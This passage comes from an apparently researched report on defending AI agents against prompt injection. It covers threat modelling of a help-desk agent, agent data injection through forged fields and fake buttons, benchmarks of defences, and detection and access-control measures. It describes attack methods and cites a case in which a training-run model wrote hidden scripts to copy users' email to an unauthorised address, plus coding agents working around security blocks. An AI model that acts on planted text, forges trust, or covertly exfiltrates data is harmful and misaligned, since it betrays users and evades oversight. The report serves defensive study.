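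The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has no input for the share of attempts that succeed. The nearest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's complexity as low, which gave a score of 9.3 out of 10. If it had chosen high and left everything else the same, the score would have been 7.5. A text that works in one attempt out of twenty could reasonably be rated either way, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make.

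A single score also can't reflect what each customer has connected to an agent. David C suggests judging the potential impact of prompt injection by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that test, the same planted ticket is a nuisance if the agent can only sort the queue, but very serious if it can open every customer's record.

Patches are also harder to verify in a model than in ordinary software. Microsoft could close the route through Teams and then check that Teams no longer passed on the request. A vendor who retrains a model to resist a planted text can check only that the text now fails more often. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) notes that even a near-perfect test score doesn't rule out adaptive attacks.

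Social engineering is again the closest parallel. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails lowers the number who click, but the company still wants a second login factor in case someone does. For an agent, "fixed" can mean that an attack route no longer exists or that an attack now works less often, and vendors should specify which they mean in their security notices.

### A worked example with STRIDE

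STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 for finding threats to software. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). An analyst diagrams the system, marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties with different authority, and checks each boundary for the six threats.

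The analyst would start with the assets of the router company's help-desk agent. Narisetty and colleagues divide an agent's assets into the data it can reach and the actions it can take. This agent can reach the customer records, the other tickets and the system prompt. It can search the records and send mail from the company's address, which customers trust.

An ordinary help-desk program would have the boundaries in the first, fourth and fifth rows below. The agent adds the other two.

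| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form to ticket queue | A stranger's text | Length, format, malicious code | Plain English written for the agent |
| Ticket queue to context | The same text, now beside the company's instructions | A label marking it as outside text | The model may follow it anyway |
| Model to the program that runs tools | A tool call | Format | Whose words led to the call |
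| Program to customer database | A search with the company's login | Login and permissions | The login opens every record |
| Program to mail server | A message to any address | Spam and malware | Whether the recipient may have the data |

All six STRIDE threats apply to the agent. A ticket's author can claim to be another customer (spoofing) or get a record changed if the agent has a tool for that (tampering). The log records that the agent sent an email but not whose text caused it (repudiation). A ticket that keeps the agent calling tools could delay other tickets (denial of service). The theft of a customer's record involves both information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

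STRIDE therefore covers the right kinds of harm, and the company doesn't need a new checklist. Mistakes are more likely when an analyst judges each part separately. Only the company's own program can call the search and mail tools, so an analyst might approve both. But the theft depends on using one after the other for the wrong person, as Chu describes. Tracing whole paths from an outsider's text to an asset helps catch this.

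**Path 1, another customer's record.** Someone writes a ticket with a passage that gets the agent to look up another customer's record and email it to them. This breaks the assumption that a request with a valid login comes from someone entitled to the result. That assumption is often reasonable in an ordinary program, because a developer has already decided which record it fetches.

**Path 2, forged proof of identity.** Suppose the company responds by adding a "verified" field to each ticket. Its login system fills in the field, and the agent may discuss an account only if the field is set to yes. An attacker who hasn't logged in submits a ticket whose body includes text that looks like a second ticket, with another customer's name and the field set to yes. The database correctly stores this text as part of the body, but the model may mistake it for a real ticket from a verified customer.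 This breaks the assumption that every system that reads a record will divide it into the same fields as the software that stored it.

The company can close the second path by having the program check the field before it runs a search for that customer. In both paths, the weak point is a decision the company left to the model but could have given to ordinary code.

A full threat model would need more paths. According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an attacker can spread the parts of an attack over several inputs that each look harmless alone, so checking tickets one at a time may miss it. Chu adds that text saved in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later. The user's own messages, which are usually assumed to be trustworthy, can also carry an attack, as happened when a link submitted the attacker's prompt to Copilot in the victim's name.

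### False data that contains no instruction

The forged ticket in the second path is an example of agent data injection, an attack described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026). The attacker's text imitates information that normally comes from trusted software, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier tool call, and doesn't give the agent any instructions. The agent continues with its user's task using the false information.

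The researchers express the difference from ordinary injection in two formulas. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U. In ordinary injection, the model responds as if A were among its instructions:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

In agent data injection, it responds as if A were among the trusted data:

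LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

An attacker can exploit the punctuation that separates one field from the next. A mail tool might give the model each email as a list of fields, with quotation marks around the contents of each. If the body of an email contains quotation marks, the tool marks them as ordinary characters. A program that reads the list follows a fixed rule and treats the marked characters as part of the body, but a model has no such rule and may treat them as the end of the field.

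The attack also differs from SQL injection in that it doesn't need exactly the right character. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with marked quotation marks and in 38.8 per cent with dollar signs instead. A filter would have to strip so many characters that it would also damage web addresses and file names. When the researchers tried one on six models, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

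They also tested finished products. In one test, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page, where an attacker has posted a review that looks like a button for reading more. The fake button carries the number the agent's software has given to the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent clicks it to read more, it buys the product instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each button an unpredictable label.

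In another test, a developer told a programming agent to apply a fix only if it came from a project maintainer. An attacker's comment included what looked like a separate comment from a maintainer, and the agent mistook the attacker's command for the maintainer's fix. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They asked for approval before running the command, but their explanation to the user was based on the same false information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

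The researchers then ran 108 such attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.2, using the AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside text | 40.7% |
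| Random field names | Adds characters that outsiders can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no tracking | The model that chooses tools never reads outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | Also labels data by its origin | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also tracks indirect influence on decisions | 0% |

By comparison, none of these set-ups let through more than 0.7 per cent of 935 older attacks that contained instructions. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the older ones were a fixed public set and Nasr and colleagues have shown that adaptive attacks do much better. It is still good evidence that protection against planted instructions doesn't carry over to planted facts.

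That is why separating instructions from data is not enough. A model that never obeyed a word of outside text could still believe a false sender's name, and the sender's name often determines what the agent should do. Even CaMeL's split design, which keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tools, let a quarter of the attacks through when it didn't track where data came from. The part that read the text had no tools, but it passed on the wrong value to the part that did. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5 per cent of its normal tasks, down from 86.5 per cent with no added defence. (A bug in CaMeL explains at least part of the poor result for normal tracking.)

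The attacker has to know how the agent's software lays out its data. He can learn this by installing the software if it runs on customers' computers. Learning it is harder when the layout exists only on the vendor's servers, and the researchers had to get the models to reveal part of it.

Researchers had worried about false information earlier. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up a news story and emails it to someone, which gives whoever controls the story control over part of the email. The model in that example correctly identifies the story as coming from a web page, whereas in agent data injection it also attributes the information to the wrong source.

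### What OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released a Top 10 list of security risks for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the leading entries. Goal hijack means redirecting an agent through injected instructions or poisoned content. Tool misuse occurs when an agent combines legitimate tools unsafely or uses them on the basis of manipulated results. Identity and privilege abuse means exploiting the rights that an agent inherits.

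These categories separate cases that the term "prompt injection" would lump together. EchoLeak was mainly a goal hijack, and the ServiceNow attack added privilege abuse. The Instagram case was privilege abuse without a visible hijack. The fake "Buy Now" button fits best under tool misuse, because the agent kept to its goal but relied on a manipulated result. SNOOP fits none of the three well, because the agent was doing research for its user with its own browser.

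The OWASP (2026) list for LLM applications in general appeared in August. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says that practitioners put prompt injection first although relatively few incidents have been recorded, so the order doesn't measure frequency. This is consistent with the cases here, most of which are demonstrations.

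MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, is organised by the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, which helps an analyst set out the steps of an attack in order. In the help desk example, a few innocent-looking questions would be reconnaissance, the planted ticket would provide entry, and the email would be exfiltration. NIST's taxonomy is more useful at the start of the analysis because it distinguishes query access from resource control, which helps the analyst identify who can reach the agent.

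Damianakis and Psounis complain that the three bodies classify attacks differently and agree on little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. OWASP's 2026 list includes mappings to the other two, which should make translation easier. The router company can use the lists as a reminder to consider privilege abuse, but it still has to decide whose requests may lead to a call for each tool.

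### Whether this is only poor access control

A sceptic could say that all these cases happen because companies give agents too much access. Narisetty and colleagues come close to this view when they call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

If Meta's account is right, the objection explains the Instagram takeovers almost completely, because checking the email address would have stopped them whatever the model did. It explains only part of ToolSiphon's success, because even when the tool checked the attacker's access rights, ToolSiphon copied most of the records at his own membership level. He was entitled to an answer drawn from any of those records, but the company objected to his collecting so many.

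The ServiceNow and Salesforce incidents are mixed cases. Tighter permissions would have reduced the damage, but the ServiceNow administrator was entitled to read the other ticket, and the Salesforce agent needed to read leads to do its job.

In EchoLeak, every permission was correct, so an ordinary access check would have found nothing wrong. The sceptic can reply that access control can be defined more broadly. Narisetty and colleagues cite the Biba model from the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data can no longer change anything more trustworthy. David C quotes a simple version for LLMs from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while processing someone's text, a model has only that person's privileges. Under that rule, Copilot could not have used the acquisition documents once it had read the stranger's email.

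This version does explain EchoLeak, but following it requires much more than setting permissions properly. Employees often want an assistant to compare an outsider's email with internal documents, which the rule would forbid. The results for CaMeL's strict tracking give some idea of how much such a rule would limit an assistant. Narisetty and colleagues also find that most such systems are better at controlling actions than at stopping leaks, especially when a secret influences a choice without appearing in it. SNOOP worked this way, because each link the agent chose depended on the user's question.

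Agents would still need ordinary access control even if they were better protected against injection. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that websites still had trouble with logins and permissions after parameterised queries became universal. It predicts similar problems for agents that pass work to each other, even when nobody sends them malicious text.

Alibaba Cloud's prompt is the hardest case for the sceptic. The developer was entitled to read his own login name and email address, had given the agent access to his computer, and had chosen to contact that server. If his agent had looked up the details and sent them, the fault would have been that the idea came from the prompt and not from him.

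## Detecting and limiting misuse that looks like normal operation

If the developer's agent had answered Alibaba Cloud's questions, its log would have shown a few routine look-ups and a web request. The router company would also struggle to detect someone using a support ticket to steal data through its help-desk agent, because the agent's actions could look like ordinary work.

### What the help desk's log would show

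Suppose a planted ticket gets the agent to email a customer's record to a thief. The log looks normal. It shows that the agent read a ticket, searched the customer database and sent an email, using the company's own login and tools the company gave it. The email went to an address at a large webmail provider, like most of that night's emails.

Checking the agent's final answer would probably do little to detect leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that such checks would have missed 95 per cent of the successful leaks in their tests of one small model.

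Some details could still differ, if the company records them.

| Clue | What a theft might look like | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the request | The ticket's text names a customer who isn't its author | A man is writing about his mother's router |
| Sequence of steps | The agent searches twice for one ticket | A customer has two accounts |
| Volume | One person's tickets open dozens of records | A landlord looks after many flats |
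| Recipient | The email address isn't on the record the agent has just opened | The customer has a new address |

The origin of a tool call is probably the most useful clue, but it is the hardest to log. The call contains a customer's name but doesn't show which sentence in the context supplied it. The program could at least save the ticket's author with each call, so that ordinary code could compare the author with the customer's record. The recipient is easier to check because the program already has both the record and the recipient's address.

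The other two clues would not reveal a simple theft, such as someone stealing an ex-partner's address. That theft uses the usual two tools in the usual order and requires only one record.

### Ten true alarms among ten thousand

Each of these checks will sometimes flag honest customers. How much that matters depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are malicious.

A large company's agents might carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones each day.

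If b is the base rate, t the share of malicious actions the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the chance that an alarm is true is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

With b = 0.00001, t = 0.99 and f = 0.01, this is about one alarm in a thousand. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms would take 834 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred people.

A detector that caught every attack would add only one true alarm every ten days. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms a day, and half of all alarms would be true.

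The company could get closer to that by requiring two clues before flagging an action. If a second check were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, the two together would flag about 100 harmless actions a day and still catch nearly all the attacks. In practice, the errors would often coincide. For example, a man who writes about his mother's router and wants the reply sent to himself would trigger the checks on both origin and recipient.

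The router company is much smaller. If its agent took 3,000 actions a night, the same detector would raise about 30 alarms, which one employee could check in a morning. But if attacks were as rare as at the larger company, a true alarm would come about once a month, after a thousand false ones. By then the employee might well be dismissing alarms out of habit.

Catching 99 per cent is also optimistic when attackers can adapt, as they did against the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

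### Honest agents that look like intruders

Security software already has trouble telling legitimate agents from attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days in June 2026 when coding agents on customers' Windows computers set off rules written to catch intruders. Counted by the number of computers affected, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocked activity, and rules against running suspicious code for 28.8 per cent.

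In one case, an add-on that Claude Code was using to automate a web browser decrypted data the browser had stored. Security software blocked the decryption because thieves do the same thing to steal passwords, though Sophos considers this case almost certainly harmless.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos' software blocked the attempt because intruders often misuse the same built-in Windows tool for downloads. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to a second tool that intruders also use, but another rule blocked that too. Security staff used to take such switching as a sign that a person was at the keyboard, because a simple script would have given up.

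Sophos has adjusted one old rule to reduce false alarms. It wants to leave other rules unchanged because decrypting saved browser data is risky whoever does it. In one case, Cursor, another coding agent, tried to make a script run every time the computer started. Sophos couldn't tell whether this was harmless because the records didn't include the script's contents.

Sophos describes the week's data as a first look and published only percentages, so readers can't tell how many agents triggered a rule or what share of all alarms were false. The examples do show that harmless agents set off these rules and that persistence has become a weaker sign of an attack.

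A help-desk agent should be easier to monitor than a coding agent because it has fewer tools. It never has a reason to decrypt a browser's data, so an alarm for that would almost never be false. But someone can steal a record through a support ticket without making the agent do anything that unusual.

### Tracing an action back to the text that caused it

A detector might do better if it could identify why an agent took an action. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a suspicious tool call and looks for the text that led to it.

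In one example, a user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to a code repository. Text planted on the website makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory. The agent also carries out the user's request, so the log mixes legitimate and malicious steps. An auditor who notices the cleared memory still has to find the access key, which would let the attacker back in.

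AgentTracer first finds the user request that came before the suspicious call and extracts the part of the log between them. A language model then reads the agent's recorded reasoning and links each tool call to the material that prompted it.

Next, the system expands the user's request into a list of permitted operations, targets and conditions. A request to send a report to an auditor, for example, also permits finding and reading the report, but not sending it to anyone else. The system marks calls outside the list and traces the sequence of calls back from the suspicious one. If the trail ends at external content, the system reports an injection and identifies where the injected text entered.

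The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, hidden among normal logs collected over five months, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. It recognised 97.3 per cent of the attacks as injections and found the exact line where the planted text entered in 94.2 per cent. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the right line in 94, while Codex, working directly from the raw logs, found it in 70.

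The researchers gave AgentTracer the suspicious call in every attack, so these aren't the error rates of a live detector. A company would need some other way to notice that call. In 100 logs without an attack, the part of AgentTracer that compares actions with the request flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5 per cent.

The complete system would raise fewer alarms because it must also trace the suspicious call back to outside content. But Yao and colleagues didn't run that check on the harmless logs, so the complete system's false-alarm rate is unknown.

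The trail would rule out less at the help desk, where almost everything the agent does starts with a stranger's ticket. The company's standing request to work through the queue also does very little to specify which records the agent may open. AgentTracer does allow a document to supply some details that the user's request leaves out, such as the payee and amount on a bill. A ticket supplies details in a similar way, but the company wouldn't want it to decide whose record the agent opens.

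AgentTracer also depends on the agent's recorded reasoning, which some products don't provide. When the researchers connected the calls only by their order in time, the detection rate fell from 98 to 78 per cent. The method therefore seems most useful after someone has discovered a theft. Finding the ticket responsible would let the router company search for copies of it and warn other customers.

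### Training against injection and a possible side effect

Developers also train models to ignore planted text, which should reduce the number of attacks a detector has to catch. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI used a model to find attacks on its browser agent and then trained the agent against them. In one demonstration, a planted email had led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI still calls prompt injection a long-term problem.

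In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that such training might have had a side effect. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the case, which occurred during a training run on 17 October. An internal research model was working on a document about health and fitness priorities when the software replaced the earlier context with a summary to save space.

The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them.

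According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said in its report that the behaviour "might be rooted in" training models to resist prompt injection, but that it was uncertain. This training has probably helped newer models resist attacks, and one case with an uncertain cause is a poor reason to give it up. The case does suggest that developers should test a retrained model for new kinds of misbehaviour as well as against old attacks.

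### Limiting access, destinations and autonomy

Some controls work even if the model follows the planted text and no detector flags it. An SC Media article by a Sophos employee recommends that companies assume an attacker will eventually control the model, and that they limit what the agent can do when that happens.

**Least privilege**, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, set the firmest limit on ToolSiphon's copying. SC Media also recommends keeping passwords away from the agent. In the strictest version, the agent only names an action and fills in a few details, while a separate program holds the password and makes the request. The article reports finding no single project that offered all of this.

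A list of allowed destinations limits where an agent can send data. When Lan and colleagues tested such a list, their agent tried to send a secret to an outside domain in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt. With a warning in the system prompt instead, the agent still leaked the secret in two-thirds of the runs. They didn't measure how many legitimate requests the list would block.

A list of approved destinations doesn't prevent leaks if a service on it can pass data elsewhere. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got data out through approved Microsoft services that would fetch any address. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a similar weakness that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran each user's code in a separate container without direct internet access, but all the containers could reach the same internal service for installing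 software. One container could leave notes there for another to read.

In a demonstration, an agent collected planted instructions from the service, read the victim's Gmail and left the results on the service for the attacker, while the victim received an ordinary reply. OpenAI has closed this route.

**Human approval** requires a person to approve an action before the model can take it. If 1,000 of the help desk's 3,000 nightly actions were emails and an employee spent 20 seconds on each, approving them would take about five and a half hours. Lan and colleagues argue that approving every request doesn't scale, and that users often can't tell whether a plausible request is malicious. They didn't test this with users, but in the study by Choi and colleagues, coding agents gave explanations based on false information when they asked for approval.

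Approval also fails if someone switches it off. Sophos observed one agent running with its permission prompts disabled. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes an attack demonstrated by Zenity Labs, in which a link created a new agent under an employee's account, connected it to apps the employee had already authorised and set every permission to "Never ask". The agent then checked for the attacker's emails every five minutes.

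The router company could ask for approval only when an email would go to an address that isn't on file. If that happened 30 times a night, the employee would need ten minutes to check the requests and would have a specific question to answer. This approval step would also be a reasonable place for the kind of ownership check that Meta lacked.

Under **Meta's Rule of Two**, as SC Media summarises it, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. The help-desk agent does all three, so by this rule it needs tighter limits.

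The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third condition is broader because it also covers changes such as a fraudulent refund. As with the trifecta, a company has to apply the rule to whole groups of agents, and removing any one of the three conditions makes an agent less useful.

### Authorisation outside the model

A narrower control lets the agent read anything but checks its actions before they take effect. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a program that sits between an agent and its tools.

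Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. SARA first records which actions, objects and recipients the user has authorised in this request. The agent may need to get the report's file name from a search result, which SARA allows. If that result also contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, SARA leaves the text visible to the agent but records that the instruction came from the search result.

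When the agent tries to send the report, SARA checks whether the action fits the request and whether each detail has support from the user or an earlier authorised step. The second recipient has support from neither. Repeating the address in later results doesn't authorise it, so an attacker can't make it look legitimate that way.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the split design that Choi and colleagues also tested, uses two models. The first writes a plan from the user's request alone, so text planted in an email or web page can't add a step to it. The second, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and supplies missing details such as a date. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and applies rules based on where each detail came from. For example, a rule might block sending a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email.

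SARA's developers compared it with CaMeL and other defences, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on two public task sets. The ranges below cover the four combinations of model and task set. The last column shows by how many percentage points each defence lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Completion rate lost |
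|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.8–33.3% | |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 13.3–26.2% | Up to 4 points, with a small gain in one case |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions against rules drawn from the user's goal | 4.3–7.0% | 4–13 points |
| Tool Filter | Restricts the available tools | 1.1–2.0% | 6–55 points |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 0.5–0.9% | 7–20 points |
| SARA | Checks authority before each action with an outside effect | 0.1–0.6% | 6–12 points |
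| CaMeL | Plans before reading outside text | 0.1–0.3% | 16–40 points |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four combinations, but it made the agent much less useful. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini's completion rate fell from 65 to 25 per cent. This happened on the task set where agents more often have to learn the next step from what they read, which makes it hard to write a plan in advance.

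SARA kept more of the agent's usefulness at a similar level of protection, though it roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Much of the protection came from its check on details such as recipients. Without this check, GPT-4o mini completed slightly more ordinary tasks on the first task set, but the attack success rate rose from 0.06 to 2.49 per cent.

These results come from SARA's own developers, who tested four fixed attack wordings on fairly small models. Adaptive attacks might do much better, as they did against MELON in tests by Nasr and colleagues. SARA also relies on a language model for some of its judgements, so an adaptive attacker might find wording that misleads that model. CaMeL should be harder to beat this way because its planning model never sees the attacker's text, although Choi and colleagues got some attacks through with false data.

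Neither design fits the help desk well. SARA trusts the user's request, but here the company asks the agent only to work through the queue, and the customers' requests are in the tickets. If the company told the agent to follow any instructions in a ticket, SARA couldn't protect it, and SARA's developers exclude that case. CaMeL would have to plan before reading the customer's request. The company could write a few safe plans in advance, such as sending a tracking number, and let the ticket determine only which one to use. The agent would then have to leave unusual requests to staff.

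Few companies seem to use such designs yet. In an article published some time after April 2026, SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or a similar design, citing Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Most agent software offers a sandbox that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, but the user often has to turn it on. Hindustan Times mentions reports that several US banks are restricting what their agents can access.

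### Two controls at the help desk

The router company can get much of the benefit from ordinary code. The first control limits the customer search to the record of the ticket's author. Customers must log in before they file a ticket, and the program takes the author's identity from the login, so the ticket's text can't change it. The second control limits outgoing email to addresses already on file for a customer.

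The table assumes the worst case, in which the model follows every planted instruction.

| Attack | Search limit only | Email limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an account with no email address on file to have a customer's record sent to him | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A customer has a neighbour's record sent to his own address on file | Stopped | Gets through | Stopped |
| An honest customer pastes a scam email into her ticket, and hidden text in it has her record sent to the scammer | Gets through | Stopped | Stopped |
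| A customer has the agent send a fraudulent message to another customer | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| A thief takes over a customer's account and asks for the record | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

The email limit fails in the second row because the thief is a customer, so his address is on the list. It would also fail in the third row if the scammer were a customer. The search limit fails in the third row because the agent may open the record of the woman who wrote the ticket.

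The company can close the fourth route by having the program take the recipient's address from the author's record, so that the model writes only the message. This would also stop a scammer who is a customer. It wouldn't help against stolen accounts, since preventing those requires better login security.

These limits would inconvenience some honest customers. The agent could no longer help the man who writes about his mother's router, and a woman who has lost access to her old mailbox would have to wait for an employee to confirm who she is.

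Neither control would stop hidden text from making the agent give a wrong answer, such as telling a customer that a scam email is genuine.
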